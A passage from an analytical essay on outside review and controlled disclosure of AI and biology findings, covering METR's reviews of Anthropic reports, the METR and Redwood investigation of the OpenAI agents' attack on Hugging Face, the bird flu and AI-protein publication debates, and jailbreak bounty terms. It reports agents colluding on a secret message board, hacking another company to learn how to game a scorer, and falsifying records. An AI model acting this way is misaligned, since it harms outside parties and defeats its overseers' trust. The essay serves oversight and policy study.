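The veto is surprising because it amounts to the power that OpenAI's publication clause gives OpenAI, and METR accepted it for the later reviews, in which Anthropic explained its own cuts more fully. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) attributes the veto to the process still being a pilot, and says that METR wants future publication review to cover only redactions. The veto was less dangerous because Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none had appeared.

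Counting redactions can also give a false impression of openness, because a document with none may still leave out most of the evidence. METR assessed the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report, but did not consider whether the public should have had the answers Anthropic gave privately to more than two dozen questions. The section METR reviewed in May had no redactions, yet it relied substantially on internal tests and a staff survey that outsiders had not seen.

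### The Frontier Risk Report

For the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR assessed four companies itself instead of commenting on one company's argument. It first negotiated agreements with the companies. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026), which advised METR on the agreements, describes a pilot in which METR had technical access to each company's models and reviewed non-public information about the models' capabilities, their alignment (roughly, whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) and the measures for controlling them. METR then wrote a separate private report for each company.

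According to METR's announcement, which backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces in part, each company could then approve the non-public evidence from its private report that METR would use in the public one. METR wrote the public report itself and says the companies had "no editorial control".

On those terms, Google, for example, could stop METR from publishing a figure about how Google uses AI agents internally, but not a general conclusion based partly on that figure. The distinction is sensible, though it will not always be clear. If METR had found that one company's agents had caused eleven serious incidents, that finding would be both a conclusion and confidential evidence. METR would need approval to publish it, or would have to make it vaguer.

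METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main conclusions, which cover the companies as a group. AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expects more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

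METR also pooled past incidents involving AI agents, drawing on public documents such as system cards, private reports from companies, and cheating in its own tests. It charted them by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it had tried to conceal. The Decoder reports dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Readers can trace the incidents from system cards back to their source, but they have only METR's description of those that companies reported privately.

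METR says that the breadth of the analysis and the depth of its confidential access let it bound the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. Readers got a firmer conclusion than the public evidence alone would support, but they cannot reproduce it.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. On 29 July OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour and publish the terms and scope of their engagement, along with their findings. After this announcement, OpenAI could not have blocked publication without attracting attention.

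The investigators were two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, working under contract to METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice when the first data proved insufficient. Greenblatt describes the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and arranged conversations with staff. METR and Redwood took no payment for the assessment.

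OpenAI restricted the report's subject much more than its text. The agreement covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in connection with the attack, and nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were. A company might well prefer that outsiders not answer those questions in public. The dates also left out much of the activity, since OpenAI itself had said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.

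OpenAI could also redact non-public information, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. In a statement reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions "except where explicitly noted". Readers therefore know where METR thinks a redaction matters, but not how many other redactions there were. This is still much better than the pilot at OpenAI earlier that summer, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions at all.

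OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. It was 37 pages long, compared with 91 for METR and Redwood's. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI's report covered the whole incident, from before the attack to the days after it, while the outside report focused on the agents' secret message board. METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts this with the one or two agents people had previously assumed were involved.

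The outside report also changed the account of why the agents broke in. In July, according to The Decoder, OpenAI had said that they did it to steal solutions to the test. METR and Redwood read the reasons that agents gave in their own reasoning before joining the attack. Most often, agents wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Other reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks. The agents had already found a general way to cheat within four hours, but they kept going because they mistakenly believed that the scorer would fail anyone who had plainly cheated. The outsiders' finding that hundreds of agents attacked another company to learn how to make their cheating look legitimate is more worrying than an attempt to steal answers.

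The two reports do not independently confirm each other. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed OpenAI's own analysis. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. Both reports also depend on records OpenAI held. The investigators could not question the internal model behind most of the activity, which OpenAI had deactivated and closed to research. Agents had deliberately falsified some recorded output in more than 7% of the transcripts, although the cases the investigators saw were easy to notice.

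OpenAI calls the result an independent investigation. That is fair for the questions METR and Redwood could ask, since OpenAI did not write their answers, but a fully independent accident investigator would also choose the questions.

### Making a redacted report useful

METR's review of the pilot report identified the conclusion that relied on redacted material, which was the claim about Opus 4.1. Readers who doubt METR's judgement therefore know to doubt that claim, and they can assess most of the case for Opus 4 directly. This is more useful than a general assurance that nothing important is missing, which readers would have to take entirely on trust.

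Giving a reason for each cut helps only if someone who has read the missing passage can correct the reason. For the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic attributed four of its five cuts to "intellectual property protection" and one to "public safety reasons". METR found that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It thought the safety label should also have mentioned operational security, and said Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. These corrections are minor, but when cuts are labeled and someone checks the labels, outsiders can at least see which reason applies to which cut.

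Pooled figures let companies disclose problems that none of them would admit to alone. Suppose four companies privately report 2, 3, 4 and 31 serious incidents (the numbers are invented). Legislators who see only the total of 40 learn that the problem is real, but not that one company accounts for more than three quarters of it. The average of ten is far from every company's figure. METR's finding that the companies' monitoring systems varied in quality has the same weakness, because a customer choosing between the companies can't tell which have the worse systems.

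Pooling also hides each company's figure less well than it appears to. If the three companies with low figures publish them, anyone can work out the fourth, since 40 − 2 − 3 − 4 = 31. Each company can also subtract its own figure from the total, and in a group of two this gives the other company's figure. Publishing the lowest and highest figures without names would be more informative than publishing a total, but in a group of four the rest of the industry would probably guess which company had the 31.

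The reviewer's disagreements are often the most useful part, because readers can weigh an objection even when they cannot see everything behind it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) contains the clearest example. Anthropic had argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. Anthropic asked them whether the model, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five initially gave answers suggesting it might. Anthropic went back to those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

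METR had seen the survey questions and had asked about the follow-up. It reported that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic's summary was inaccurate. It also pointed out that the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero, so sixteen such answers cannot show that a risk is very low. METR agreed that the risk was very low but called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It had other reasons for its conclusion, such as its own tests and the months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a risky field of science. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but let METR publish it.

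Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR published this information, which readers of Anthropic's report alone would not have had. METR wrote that it was now slightly less worried about that ability, but thought it slightly more likely that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected errors.

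Disagreements can disappear during drafting, however, because the developer revises its text in response to them. The revisions are welcome, but they keep readers from seeing what the developer originally got wrong. In 2025 METR disclosed only that an earlier version of its review had listed 17 minor and six significant issues, compared with nine and three in the published version. For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published its reviews of both the February and the March drafts, and appended the text of every complaint it had dropped in between. It also marked where a private answer from Anthropic had led it to withdraw or soften an objection. Publishing these details embarrasses the developer somewhat but reveals almost nothing that a competitor or a criminal could use, so there seems to be little reason for any such review to omit them.

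### Committing to a withheld text

A cryptographic commitment lets a reader check later that nobody has altered a withheld passage. It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same string.

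If Anthropic withheld the sentence "Opus 4 used 3.0 times the effective compute of its predecessor" (the figure is invented), it could run the sentence through the hash function SHA-256 and print the resulting string in its place. Anthropic could then publish the sentence three years later, when the figure no longer had commercial value. Anyone could hash the published sentence and compare the result with the string in the old report. If Anthropic had changed 3.0 to 2.0 to make its earlier argument look better, the strings would not match.

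This simple version has a serious flaw, because a competitor can guess. If the figure lies between 0.1 and 100.0 and has one decimal place, there are only 1,000 possible sentences. A laptop can hash all of them in well under a second and see which one matches. The remedy is to add a long random string *r*, which stays secret, to the message *m* before hashing:

*c* = SHA-256(*r* + *m*)

Here the plus sign means joining the two texts, and *c* is the string that Anthropic prints. If *r* is 128 random bits, it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A competitor who tested a trillion values a second would need roughly ten billion billion years to try them all with a single candidate sentence. To open the commitment, Anthropic publishes *r* and *m* together.

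Commitments would work especially well alongside a reviewer like METR. If METR reads the passage and confirms that it matches the printed string, Anthropic cannot have committed to gibberish or to a more flattering sentence than the one METR saw. Once the passage is published, readers can also check METR's judgment by seeing whether the text was intellectual property and whether the public lost little by its omission. A company could also open a commitment to one person, such as a legislator with security clearance, who could then be sure of reading the same text as the reviewer.

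Commitments have considerable limits. They prove only that a text is unchanged, so a false compute estimate would still pass the test. A company could refuse to open a commitment if the passage turned out to be embarrassing, and only a contract or a law could set a date for opening it. Some passages, such as working details for making a weapon, should never be opened to the public. If the company loses *r*, nobody can check anything, and if it makes one commitment to a whole report, it has to reveal the whole report to prove a single line. Using a separate string for each redaction avoids the second problem. It also stops a company from publishing many unlabelled strings for different versions and later opening the most convenient one.

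Paul Bricman's 2023 proposal for "hashmarks" applies hashing to tests of dangerous knowledge. Test writers usually publish the correct answers with the questions, but in a test about biological weapons the answers are the hazard. In a hashmark, experts publish the questions openly but give each answer only as a hash. A tester asks a model a question, hashes its answer and compares the result with the published hash, so the tester can calculate a score without holding the answer key. Of the layers of a finding, this would publish the test design and the score but withhold one dangerous part of the working details.

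Hashmarks are easier to break than commitments. The tester has to be able to compute the hash unaided, so it cannot include a secret random string. An attacker can therefore guess the answer, just as a competitor could guess the compute figure. A deliberately slow hash function slows each guess, but if it takes a tenth of a second and there are 10,000 plausible answers, the attacker needs less than 17 minutes. Hashmarks are safest when the right answer is one of an enormous number of possibilities. They become riskier as models improve, because an attacker can have a model produce likely answers and use the hash to learn which is correct. Answers must also take one exact form, since a different spelling gives a different hash, and this rules out most tests in which an agent carries out a long task. Because the answer key is hidden, scientists cannot check it for mistakes.

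### The objection that readers must trust the reviewer

Readers still have to trust METR, which reads the hidden text under a non-disclosure agreement, needs the companies' goodwill to get access again, and has worked under a veto. A sceptic could say that an approving sentence from such a reviewer is worth little more than the same sentence from the company. Having a second organisation, Redwood, at OpenAI does not help much, because it and METR worked as one small team and published one set of findings.

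The best reply is that reviewers have found things the companies missed or got wrong. During the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on its models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A model under such pressure may learn to write reassuring reasoning, which would be poor evidence of its intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An ordinary reader could not have started that exchange. METR was also willing to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate while Anthropic held a veto, which is some reason to believe METR when it approves.

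This reply is convincing about honest mistakes but much weaker about deception. The error about training came to light because Anthropic checked properly and reported an awkward answer. A company determined to mislead could have repeated its first answer. To guard against this, METR got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's written answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. Although it found no substantial inconsistencies, one volunteer's interview offers little reassurance. Readers of a redacted report therefore still depend on the developer's honesty, even if they trust the reviewer completely.

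How much this matters depends on what people use the reports for. Sato defended OpenAI's review of METR's GPT-5 report as reasonable for a public document that was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". That defence is fair for a voluntary report that adds to public knowledge, but it would not cover one that a government or a customer treats as an audit. METR's statements about redactions are not equivalent to those of an auditor with the power to demand documents.

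## Withheld details in biology papers: bird flu in 2012 and AI-designed proteins in 2025

METR read the passages that companies cut from their reports, but other scientists had no way to ask for them. Controlled access would give them a way: whoever holds the withheld part of a finding shows it to vetted readers on agreed conditions, and everyone else gets the rest. In 2012 the US government tried and failed to arrange this for two papers on bird flu, and the journals published both with their methods. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft arranged it for a paper on AI-designed proteins.

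### The two bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, health authorities had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths by February 2013. The virus does not pass easily from person to person, and in 2011 scientists did not know whether it ever could. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered it so that it travelled through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his team's paper to the American journal *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison sent his to the British journal *Nature*.

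US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, whether the journals should print the papers. The board voted unanimously against printing either in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) announced the advice on 20 December. The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusion, that H5N1 had more potential to spread between mammals than people had believed, but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never before recommended withholding details. In 2005 it had reviewed papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic virus and advised publishing them openly.

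The board had no legal authority over what the journals printed, and the government passed on its recommendations as a request (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The editors would consider printing the papers without the details only if the flu researchers and health officials who needed those details could get them some other way. The government said it was working on this.

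### Why nobody could pass on the details

American law offered few options between full publication and secrecy. Under a standing federal directive, the government can restrict fundamental research only by classifying it, the Congressional Research Service notes. Classifying the flu papers would have kept them from many of the foreign scientists the board wanted to reach.

Export controls made it difficult to share the research with even a small group. When the board met again in March 2012, officials needed special licences from the American and Dutch governments before the international experts could read the new drafts. NPR's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) adds that the experts got only paper copies and had to give them back. Supplying laboratories and health ministries around the world would have been much harder.

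Somebody also had to run the system for sharing the full details. *The Fight over Flu*, a comment in *Nature*, asked who would decide which people got them and who would stop those people from passing them on. Ken Berns, a member of the board, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international way to share the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 experts together in Geneva to discuss the papers. They agreed that redaction was not viable for these two papers, because nobody could set up a lawful way of sharing the details quickly enough to meet the public health need. The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012) notes that they thought such a system might be necessary in future. According to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for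 full publication* (2012), two of the experts did not support the alternative of publishing in full: Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that had paid for the research.

The 22 included Fouchier and Kawaoka. Peter Sandman, a risk communications consultant, told CIDRAP News that the heavy presence of scientists would tilt such a group against restrictions, as would the WHO's wish to protect a fragile agreement under which countries share flu viruses. Protecting that agreement is in the WHO's institutional interest, but it is also a legitimate public health reason, because countries that supply virus samples may stop doing so if Americans keep the results to themselves.

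### The board's reversal

On 29 and 30 March 2012 the NSABB reviewed revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out both sides of the divided vote. They disagreed first about the facts. The majority thought the mutations in the papers did not appear to produce a virus that was both airborne between ferrets and highly dangerous to them. The minority thought the mutations in Fouchier's paper did, and that the paper would help someone misuse the research in the near future. Kawaoka's paper worried them less because his team had worked with milder strains. One author had told the board that the altered virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into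 the windpipe or nose, and the members evidently disagreed about how dangerous that made it.

The board's members also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected that knowing the mutations would help officials recognise a threatening strain in birds or pigs. The minority replied that surveillance was too slow to catch such a strain before it spread, and that watching for these mutations could distract people from other mutations that mattered more in nature. In a later report the board conceded that such assessments "ultimately depend upon informed but subjective judgments".

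The majority did not list the impossibility of controlled access among its reasons for changing its mind, but Berns says that it influenced the change, and the two accounts are compatible. At the March meeting, the board asked whether the government had found a way to share the details and learned that it had not. The members therefore had to choose between giving the details to everyone and keeping them from nearly everyone, including people who might have used them to prepare for a pandemic. The reversal is only weak evidence that they would have rejected controlled access if it had been available.

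Outsiders could not properly check the decision either, because the board met in closed session, heard a classified security briefing and considered unpublished data on the spread of the virus. The Scientist's *Flu Review Criticized* reports the objections of one member, Michael Osterholm, who had voted to publish only one of the papers. In a leaked letter quoted by Science 2.0, a participant claimed that the organisers had chosen the agenda and speakers "to produce the outcome that occurred".

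The US government accepted the board's new advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, after a five-month delay (Kmietowicz, 2012, *Research on potential of bird flu virus to spread between humans*). Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch export office, which attracted far less attention than the American board but, unlike the board, had the legal power to stop him. Dutch export controls had already prevented him from even discussing his work in detail at a meeting in London. The Dutch authorities granted him a licence (TheBlaze, 2012, *Scientists granted rights to publish bird flu study with possible pandemic implications*), and *Science* published his paper later that year.

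*Nature*'s editors concluded that "where there is a benefit to public health or science, publish!" Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, wanted officials to set up a way of sharing sensitive details before the next case. The NSABB agreed with Alberts but acknowledged in its November 2012 *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* that no such system existed.

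The draft report also lists four features that may justify restricting a paper on bird flu:

- the research produces a strain that could do substantial harm
- the harm could come soon
- vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures are missing or inadequate
- somebody could misuse the work with little further information and ordinary skills

One of the four may be serious enough to decide the matter alone. The third suggests waiting to publish until a countermeasure is widely available, a remedy the flu researchers did not have.

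### AI-designed proteins and the screening of DNA orders

The Microsoft-led team could wait for a countermeasure, because the weakness it found was in software. Biologists order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, which screen orders for sequences that could produce something dangerous. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, by its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, describes how AI tools for designing proteins could rework known toxins, such as ricin, so that the screening no longer recognised them. Microsoft's summary of the team's 2025 paper in *Science*, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, says that thousands of redesigned versions passed the screening. The team ran these tests on computers, so they do not establish that each redesigned protein would have been toxic.

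Horvitz began the work in the autumn of 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop. The team borrowed coordinated disclosure from computer security and treated the weakness as a "zero-day", a flaw with no patch. It worked in secret for ten months with partners that included DNA suppliers and biosecurity organisations. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists contributors from two of the suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. The partners wrote and distributed updates to the screening software, and the team delayed publication until companies had widely adopted them. A preprint on the process and results appeared in December 2024, and *Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025.

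This is the favourable case in Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis of disclosure, since defenders could install a fix before attackers read about the flaw. No update sent to a few companies could have protected people from bird flu in 2012, when the NSABB considered the available countermeasures inadequate for a widespread outbreak.

### How the tiered release works

*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it described the study too vaguely for anyone to reproduce. Horvitz told The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, that he was not surprised, since the team wanted to prevent the wrong people from replicating the work. The solution was to publish the paper and have someone else look after the dangerous data and code.

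The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, controls access to the withheld material. It sorts the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most hazardous software. Researchers who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts then judges whether each applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. The committee can approve access to the data without the software. Successful applicants must sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive anything.

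The arrangement also provides for lifting the restriction once the risks subside, but Horvitz gives no date and does not say who would decide. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over the material. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme in perpetuity, which deals with the problem Berns described, that nobody wanted the job.

| | Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | AI-designed proteins, 2025 |
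|---|---|---|
| Who vets readers | Nobody, because the US government found no workable system | IBBIS, through a committee of biosecurity experts |
| Who pays | No agency took on the task | Microsoft, through an endowment |
| How long the restriction lasts | Just over three months, from the announced advice to its reversal | Until the risks subside |
| Whether other scientists can replicate the work | Not from the redacted versions, but the published papers include the methods | Yes, if IBBIS approves them |

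Microsoft believes no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to an information hazard before. The team had some advantages over the government in 2012. It controlled the material from the start, nobody outside was waiting for the details to prepare for a pandemic, and it had two years to make arrangements.

### Objections to controlled access

Some of the officials and experts the team consulted urged full transparency, so that other scientists could reproduce the study and build on it. Horvitz replies that approved researchers can do both. This answer works well for a biologist at a well-known university, but less well for a capable outsider with no affiliation to put on the form, like the programmer who rebuilt ARC Evals' agent on his laptop. Non-disclosure terms may also keep an approved researcher who disagrees with the paper from publishing the evidence, which would leave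 other readers unable to tell who was right.

IBBIS, which decides who gets the data, is not fully independent of the work. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS contributed to the project, and Microsoft funds the programme. A scientist who suspects that the updated screening still performs badly therefore has to request the data from an organisation with a stake in the answer. The endowment limits this problem somewhat, because IBBIS already has the money and need not please Microsoft every year. Publishing the number of requests and refusals, with reasons, would help more.

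Critics of the 2012 plan worried that it was unfair to other countries, and the NSABB's own majority feared that other governments would think the United States was withholding information that could protect their people. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, Keim replied that the board had never meant to keep the details from anyone with a legitimate need, or to let the United States dominate a global issue. He seems to have been sincere, but his reply depended on a system for sharing the details, and no such system existed. An international non-profit is probably a more acceptable gatekeeper than the US government, but it still has to decide which needs are legitimate, and Sandman's complaint about the flu debate applies to its experts too. He said that "How safe is safe enough?" is a question about values that should be answered by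 society, not by scientists "who have a horse in the race".

Companies have updated their screening, but there may still be reason to keep the protein data private. Horvitz claims only that the updates made screening "significantly more AI-resilient", not that they fixed it completely, so someone with the withheld software might still find designs that get through. Any remaining gap is also what an honest researcher would most want to study, so the committee will find the most useful requests the hardest to decide.

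Horvitz argues that the scheme could be a template for other fields. He mentions chemistry and "emerging technologies", and includes AI among the fields where researchers must decide how to share methods that could reveal risks. He recommends the scheme's tiers, vetting of readers, usage agreements, and provisions for declassification and for a successor. He does not discuss findings about unreleased models, which a vetted reader could not reproduce from the method alone.

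## Confidential reporting programmes for safeguard bypasses

Microsoft's team followed coordinated disclosure for its paper on AI-designed proteins, reporting the problem privately before publishing. AI companies also invite outsiders to report safeguard bypasses privately, and pay up to $50,000 for a bypass, but their terms mostly don't provide for publication afterwards.

### How researchers disclose software flaws

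A researcher who finds a security flaw in a web browser, for example, sends the vendor a private report with enough detail to reproduce it. The vendor confirms the flaw, then writes and distributes a fix. The researcher then publishes, so that users know why they should update and other vendors can look for the same mistake in their own products.

Confidential reporting only works if the researcher can publish after a deadline. If the researcher has to wait for a fix, a vendor can prevent publication by never fixing the flaw, and an unpublished flaw doesn't hurt the vendor until somebody exploits it. Meanwhile, users face a risk they don't know about, perhaps from criminals who found the same flaw independently.

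Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to release a fix and publishes any flaw still unfixed at that point. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team publishes 30 days after the fix to give users time to install it, so a flaw fixed on day 85 becomes public on day 115. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and vendors, has a stricter *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. It publishes after 45 days whether or not a fix exists, though it allows for earlier or later publication in exceptional cases. CERT/CC wants to balance the public's need to know against the vendor's need for time to respond. Its reasons for publishing early include evidence that attackers are already using the flaw and a vendor's denial that the flaw exists.

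In 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces within about a week that it has reported a flaw (Willis, 2025). It names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, and withholds everything else. Project Zero therefore publishes one layer of a finding, the bare conclusion, months before another, the working details. The trial also covers Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding flaws.

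### The Volkswagen paper

A court can stop this process even when the researchers have given ample warning. In 2012 Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and his colleagues Roel Verdult and Barış Ege of Radboud University in Nijmegen worked out how to defeat Megamos Crypto, a chip in car keys that a car checks by radio before the engine can start. Volkswagen and many other manufacturers used it. The researchers warned the chip's maker about nine months before they were due to present their paper, *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, at a conference in August 2013.

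At Volkswagen's request, the High Court in London barred publication in June 2013 until a full trial. The researchers had extracted the chip's secret algorithm from a commercial program for copying keys, and the judge thought Volkswagen would probably be able to show that the algorithm had got into that program through a breach of confidence. He weighed academic free speech against the security of millions of cars and gave security more weight. Volkswagen had been willing to accept a version of the paper without the algorithm, but the researchers had refused to publish one.

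The trial never took place. After negotiations, the paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence missing, which described a component of the chip's calculations.

Publication therefore came about 33 months after the first warning, compared with three months under Project Zero's rule for an unfixed flaw. During that time car owners and insurers lacked a good explanation of how a thief might start a locked car without its key. A determined thief could already get the algorithm the court was protecting, because the program containing it had been on sale since about 2009. But the program did not explain how to attack the algorithm, as the paper did, which makes the judge's decision more reasonable. Still, two more years did little for cars already on the road, because a software patch can't be sent to the chip in a key.

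The redaction did far less harm than the delay. Other cryptographers could still follow the attacks and judge whether they would work, although anyone who wanted to repeat them exactly had to find the missing component elsewhere. If removing one sentence was enough in 2015, the parties could probably have avoided the two-year delay by agreeing to that cut in 2013. But Volkswagen was then asking for a larger cut, which the researchers refused.

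### Two bounties at Anthropic

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic runs one for security and another for model safety, and the two have very different rules on publication.

The security bounty covers flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code. In the version of 7 May 2026, Anthropic writes, "We fully support researchers' right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities they discover." But it also asks researchers to coordinate the timing with the company, and not to reveal even that a flaw exists until they have its written confirmation. It isn't clear whether this means confirmation that the flaw is real, which Anthropic promises elsewhere in the policy, or permission to publish. In the first case the researcher could publish soon afterwards, and in the second Anthropic has a veto. The policy is weaker than Project Zero's because it sets no deadline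 in either case.

The security bounty does not cover bypasses, which fall under the other programme, described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). That programme pays up to $35,000 for a new "universal jailbreak", a single technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of harmful questions, in this case about biological threats. Applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may then say publicly that the programme exists and that they take part in it. Without Anthropic's consent, they may not disclose any bypass ("even resolved ones"), the test questions, details of the safeguards, information about the models, the names of other participants, or anything else related to the programme.

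Suppose a participant reports on 1 March that a bypass gets answers to eight of ten test questions, and Anthropic blocks it on 20 March. Under Project Zero's rule, a full report would appear on 19 April. Hardly anyone would want that report published, because it would contain a method for getting help with biological weapons. But the participant also can't publish the success rate, how long the fix took, or the fact that a bypass existed. Someone who tried for a month and failed can't publish that result either, although it would be good news for Anthropic and no use to an attacker.

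Keeping the test questions and safeguard details secret is easy to defend. Publishing the questions would let participants prepare for them, and would show others what to ask by revealing what experts consider dangerous. Publishing details of the safeguards would help people attack them. But these reasons don't justify withholding whether participants bypassed the safeguards.

The terms also treat the two sides unequally. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them. It can therefore announce that its safeguards held up well, while the people best placed to dispute this need its permission to reply. There is no evidence that Anthropic has used the terms this way. A company does need the right to learn from the reports it buys, but it can have that right without silencing the people who submit them.

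In the security bounty, Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. The model safety terms contain no such promise, and their ban on disclosing a bypass outside the programme has no exception for other developers. Read literally, the terms require a participant whose bypass also works on a Google model to get Anthropic's consent before warning Google.

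Secrecy made more sense when these programmes began. In the version announced in May 2025, participants attacked safeguards that Anthropic had not yet deployed, so no customer was relying on them (Anthropic, 2025). The current programme covers the safeguards on Anthropic's most advanced public model.

Companies can publish the results of bypass programmes without revealing the techniques. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports the outcome of an earlier eight-level challenge that Anthropic ran with HackerOne, a company that hosts bounties. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions, and four teams shared $55,000. One team passed every level with a universal bypass, one with a nearly universal bypass, and two with several different bypasses. These results show that the safeguards stopped nearly everybody but could be beaten,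 without showing attackers how. Anthropic could publish the same figures every year for its permanent programme, along with the time it took to respond to each success, but its terms do not require it to.

### OpenAI's bounties and the Fable 5 programme

OpenAI has run a series of bounties for universal bypasses of its biological safeguards. OpenAI (2025) opened one in July 2025, offering $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to all ten test questions. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2025) followed in August, and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026), with five questions, in April 2026. All three use the same disclosure wording, which says the non-disclosure agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". "Findings" includes the conclusion and the score. OpenAI's descriptions mention no exception for resolved bypasses and no end date for the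 duty of confidentiality.

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned these temporary contests into a permanent private programme and doubled the main reward to $50,000. Applicants still sign a non-disclosure agreement. The programme has no end date, so it lacks the occasion to publish results that the end of a two-month contest might have provided. Researchers who stay outside the programme to remain free to speak also give up a larger reward than before.

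OpenAI's public safety bounty, launched in March, excludes safeguard bypasses, and OpenAI directs people who find them to its private campaigns (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty covers AI agents that an attacker can hijack, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways round its account controls. Hijackings must work at least half the time to qualify. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the programme pays up to $7,500 and follows the rules of OpenAI's older security bounty, with additions. Under those rules, as OpenAI sets them out, researchers keep the details confidential until its security team authorises their release, which the team aims to do within 90 days. Researchers gain no right to publish if the team misses that target, but they can cite it in a complaint.

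| | Anthropic, security | Anthropic, model safety | OpenAI, safety | OpenAI, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it pays for | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Universal bypasses that reveal biological information | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, weak account controls | Universal bypasses of biological safeguards |
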